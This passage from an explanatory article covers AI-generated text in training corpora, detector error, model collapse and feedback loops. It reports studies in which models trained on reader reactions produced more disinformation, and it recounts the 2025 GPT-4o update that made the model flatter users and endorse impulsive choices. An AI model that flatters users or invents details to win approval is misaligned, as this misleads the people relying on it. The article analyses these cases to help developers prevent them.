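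Estimates for the wider web differ because they count different things. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew Research Center ran a detector over almost half a million English pages from Common Crawl. In the July 2026 crawl, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, up from about 2% five years earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, over a third did. The marketing firm Graphite counted only new articles and found that AI's share had stayed at around half since early 2025 (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026). Developers can use the 10% figure for a whole crawl and a range of a third to a half for its newest pages.

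### What detectors get wrong

All these figures leave out short posts because detectors need a fair amount of text. Pangram requires at least 50 words, about twice the length of a thirty-token post. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) set a minimum of 250 tokens in *Machines in the Crowd?*, their study of 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024, which left 9.0 million of 38.1 million comments. AI text was rare among those comments, with a monthly peak of 8.5% in a forum for teenagers. Its share of the other 29 million is unknown.

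Detectors also flag people. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, ran an open detector on 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026, and it put 23.2% in its "AI-generated" class. It put 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT in the same class, and nearly all of those must be mistakes. If the detector catches every AI-written post, the true share is

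$$\frac{23.16 - 6.56}{100 - 6.56} = 17.8\%$$

and if it catches only four in five, the true share is 22.6%. More than half of the older posts landed in the two classes between "human-written" and "AI-generated", so the detector is a poor guide to which posts a person wrote with some help.

An error rate of 6.6% is less acceptable in a filter than in a survey. If AI wrote 10,000 of 100,000 posts, a filter that caught them all would also remove about 5,900 of the 90,000 human posts, or 37% of everything it removed. If AI wrote only 3,000 of the 100,000, human posts would make up 68% of the removals.

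The detector may also wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. Wu and colleagues found the highest average AI scores among authors in Brazil, at 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 in the United States. When they counted only posts in English, the Brazilian average dropped to 0.48. Those English posts come from just 118 authors, who may not be typical, but the drop suggests that the detector was partly reacting to Portuguese. A developer who filtered with it could remove human-written Brazilian posts, just as toxicity filters remove posts in African American English.

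### Model collapse

Most research on AI text in training data concerns a broader problem than a single rumour. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. At first the models lose rare content. Later, their output varies much less and bears little resemblance to the original data.

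They trace it to three kinds of error: a finite sample misses some of what the previous model could have written, a model may be too simple to represent its data, and the training procedure may not find the best model available.

Sampling alone can cause collapse. Suppose one post in 1,000 uses an unusual dialect word, and each model learns from 1,000 posts written by the previous model. The chance that none of those posts contains the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, no later model will learn the word.

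The same thing happens to a normal distribution, the bell curve. Draw 100 samples from one, fit a new curve to them, throw the samples away, draw 100 more from the new curve, and repeat. The usual maximum-likelihood fit estimates the variance (the spread) as the average squared distance from the samples' own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/n on average, where n is the number of samples. After k rounds,

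$$E[\sigma_k^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma_0^2$$

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% a round, leaving 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original, after 100 rounds. The median across runs is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs that keep a wide spread raise the average.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in each variance estimate but doesn't prevent the collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1 if the rounds continue forever. The average variance across runs stays at its starting value because a shrinking number of runs have very large variances that offset the rest.

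The speed of model collapse depends on how many samples each round of training uses. With 10,000 samples a round, the expected variance is still 99% of the original after 100 rounds, which would be decades of model releases. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) worked out the rates for several simple distributions and concluded that forgetting is slow when there are many samples.

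Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that replacement, and repeated the process. By the fifth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a remark about something translated into more than 100 languages. Perplexity on the original articles also got worse, though the paper's wording, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. When they mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each round of training, the damage was minor.

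Their set-up probably sped up the loss of variety. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so their output favoured common wording even before any retraining. In the rumour formula, this corresponds to an m above 1 for wording that is already common.

### Keeping the old data

In the experiment without original articles, each generation's text replaced everything before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, compared this approach with adding each generation's text to the existing data. Replacing the data led towards collapse, while accumulating it kept the error bounded.

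The bell curve shows why. Keep every sample, and add 100 new ones in each round from a curve fitted to the whole pool. By round k the new samples are only one part in k of the pool, and the expected variance falls in that round by a fraction

$$\frac{1}{100 \times k^2}$$

The variance falls by 1% in the first round, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third. These losses shrink so quickly that the variance levels off at about 98.4% of the original, however many rounds follow. After 100 rounds of replacement, it is 37% of the original.

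Even bounded error can make a model worse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which a model trained on accumulated data ended up worse than one trained purely on real data, because the pool filled with synthetic text. It also cites work in which adding only the newest model's text to the real data avoided collapse, as long as the synthetic share was small.

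Large web corpora much more closely resemble the accumulating case. Old pages stay in the archive, people keep writing new ones, and Pew found no significant signs of AI in about nine in ten pages from the latest crawl. They have more fresh human data than the bell-curve example, which gets none after the first round, but they are also messier because many different models write the web's AI text. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that researchers have done little work on the long-term effects of that mix.

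Updating a model on recent posts is closer to replacing the old data than adding to it. If a company trained each month on only the last month's LinkedIn posts, AI would have written perhaps a third of the text, and the old human posts would be missing. Errors can also grow on a narrow subject without growing across the whole corpus. If residents wrote 50 posts about Eastmere's water and chatbots wrote 200, AI's share on that subject would be 80%, as in the case where the rumour grew to half of all posts.

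The evidence on model size is thin. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulating data helped across a range of model sizes. Shumailov and colleagues expect extra capacity to both help and hurt, because a more flexible model can represent the true data better but can also fit the noise in its sample. A larger model can't bring back a dialect word that its training text no longer contains, though a larger training set makes the word less likely to disappear. More capable models may well increase the share of posts that AI writes, but they may also exaggerate less. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is bigger.

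### Training for reactions

The other loop needs no AI-written posts in the corpus. Suppose a model writes two posts about the same event, readers pick one, and the developer trains the model on the winner. If 5% of its posts contain an invented detail, and such a post beats an accurate one 60% of the time, the share among the winners is

$$0.05^2 + 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.6 = 5.95\%$$

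If the next model copies the winning posts exactly, 5.95% of its own posts will be inaccurate, and after ten rounds the share will be about 25%. If readers preferred accurate posts, the share would fall in the same gradual way.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran one round of this feedback loop with two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Each model wrote pairs of social media posts on 1,024 news articles, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 readers with different biographies, chose between them. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the posts that most readers preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, each model also learned to predict what the readers thought of the posts. The researchers then had the fine-tuned models write posts on 1,024 new articles and used GPT-4o to check them for disinformation and encouragement of harmful behaviour.

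| Model and training | Wins against the original model | Posts with disinformation | Posts encouraging harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | – | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, winning posts | 55.4% | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, original | – | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, winning posts | 52.8% | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% | 1.37% |

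The paper's abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. These figures are for Qwen trained with text feedback, the worst of the four results, where disinformation rose from roughly 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The 7.5% is how far the model's win rate rose above an even 50%. Llama also won more often after the same training, but its disinformation fell by 29%. Competing for an audience can therefore teach a model to invent things, but whether it does depends on the model.

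In one small invention, the trained model's post gave 80 deaths for a bombing in Quetta, where the article had reported at least 78. The readers saw only the posts, so they couldn't check the number. El and Zou also tested real people, but only on sales pitches, and they preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons. The models were trained for one round at one size, so the study can't show whether the errors compound or how they change with scale.

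AI-written posts may also get more reactions, which would connect the two feedback loops. Wu and colleagues compared each LinkedIn author's posts with one another and found that engagement was 1.5% higher for each 0.1 rise in the AI score. Length explained most of the difference, and a lack of links, which makes posts harder for a developer to check, explained about a third. The study is observational, and authors who care more about attention may use AI more.

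The pattern changes, though, when a developer selects popular posts from an archive, because this compares posts by different authors. Before any adjustment, posts with a 0.1 higher AI score had about 3% fewer reactions and 10% more comments. Choosing LinkedIn posts by likes might therefore slightly reduce the AI share of the data, while choosing them by comments would increase it.

### The GPT-4o update

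User reactions can make a finished product worse, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, had reached all users by 25 April. It made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

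In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It didn't publish a test of the update without the ratings, so how much they contributed to the flattery is uncertain.

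The checks before release failed for a related reason. Users in a small trial liked the new model, but the new reward had trained it to be liked. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it launched the model based on the user trial. It has since promised to add such a test and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

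These were ratings of private chats, which differ from public likes. A company that owns a platform and a chatbot could train on data from both, and X's help page allows for that.

### Finding a loop and breaking it

An archive of posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the simplest protection against AI text, because a post's date is easier to verify than its style. In the rumour example with AI writing 80% of new posts, if half of each update comes from an archive in which 10% of the posts on the subject repeat the rumour, the rumour settles at 11.5% instead of 50%. The archive has to keep the dates and the original wording, since people edit old posts. It contains nothing recent, and it keeps any biases its users had.

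For newer posts, labels added at the source are more reliable than detectors. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that 17 of 40 social media platforms offered their own AI tools, and those platforms could record which posts were made with them. More of the platforms, 27 of the 40, had rules on AI content, but rules produce labels only if someone applies them. LinkedIn instead added a button for reporting AI "slop" and replaced its AI rewriting tool with a proofreader (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). Readers' reports are noisy labels because people may press the button on any post they dislike.

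Developers shouldn't delete every post labeled as AI-written, because some contain new observations. If a resident has a chatbot tidy up her account of her own tap water, a developer could keep the post. The developer could count a bot's rewrites of forty existing posts as copies, since they add no observations.

Reactions are safer as a small part of the reward than as the main part. The developer can cap their weight and exclude them on health, news and politics, where readers often can't tell whether an answer is right. It can also train versions of the model with none, half and all of that weight and compare their factual errors. If errors rise with the weight, the reactions are the likely cause. OpenAI's account is a reason to test the whole update as well, since changes that looked harmless separately may have done damage in combination.

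All of this needs a test that neither feedback loop can influence. People should write the questions and check the answers against sources such as laboratory reports and official records. The developer should keep the test off the web and never use it to choose training data. Users' approval can't replace the test, and a model's approval is a weak substitute if that model was trained on the same posts. To catch early collapse, the test should also measure loss separately on dialects and rare subjects.

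A developer can run the same test on successive versions of a model to see whether an error is levelling off. Suppose three versions repeat false claims in 10%, 11% and 11.6% of answers. The second rise is 0.6 times the first, and if that ratio holds, the rate will level off at 12.5%. A ratio above 1 would mean the error is compounding. The test has to be large, because chance can shift each score by about a point with 1,000 questions. To find the cause of a worrying trend, the developer can train two small models that differ only in whether their data includes recent posts labelled as AI-written. A second pair can differ only in whether they learned from user reactions.
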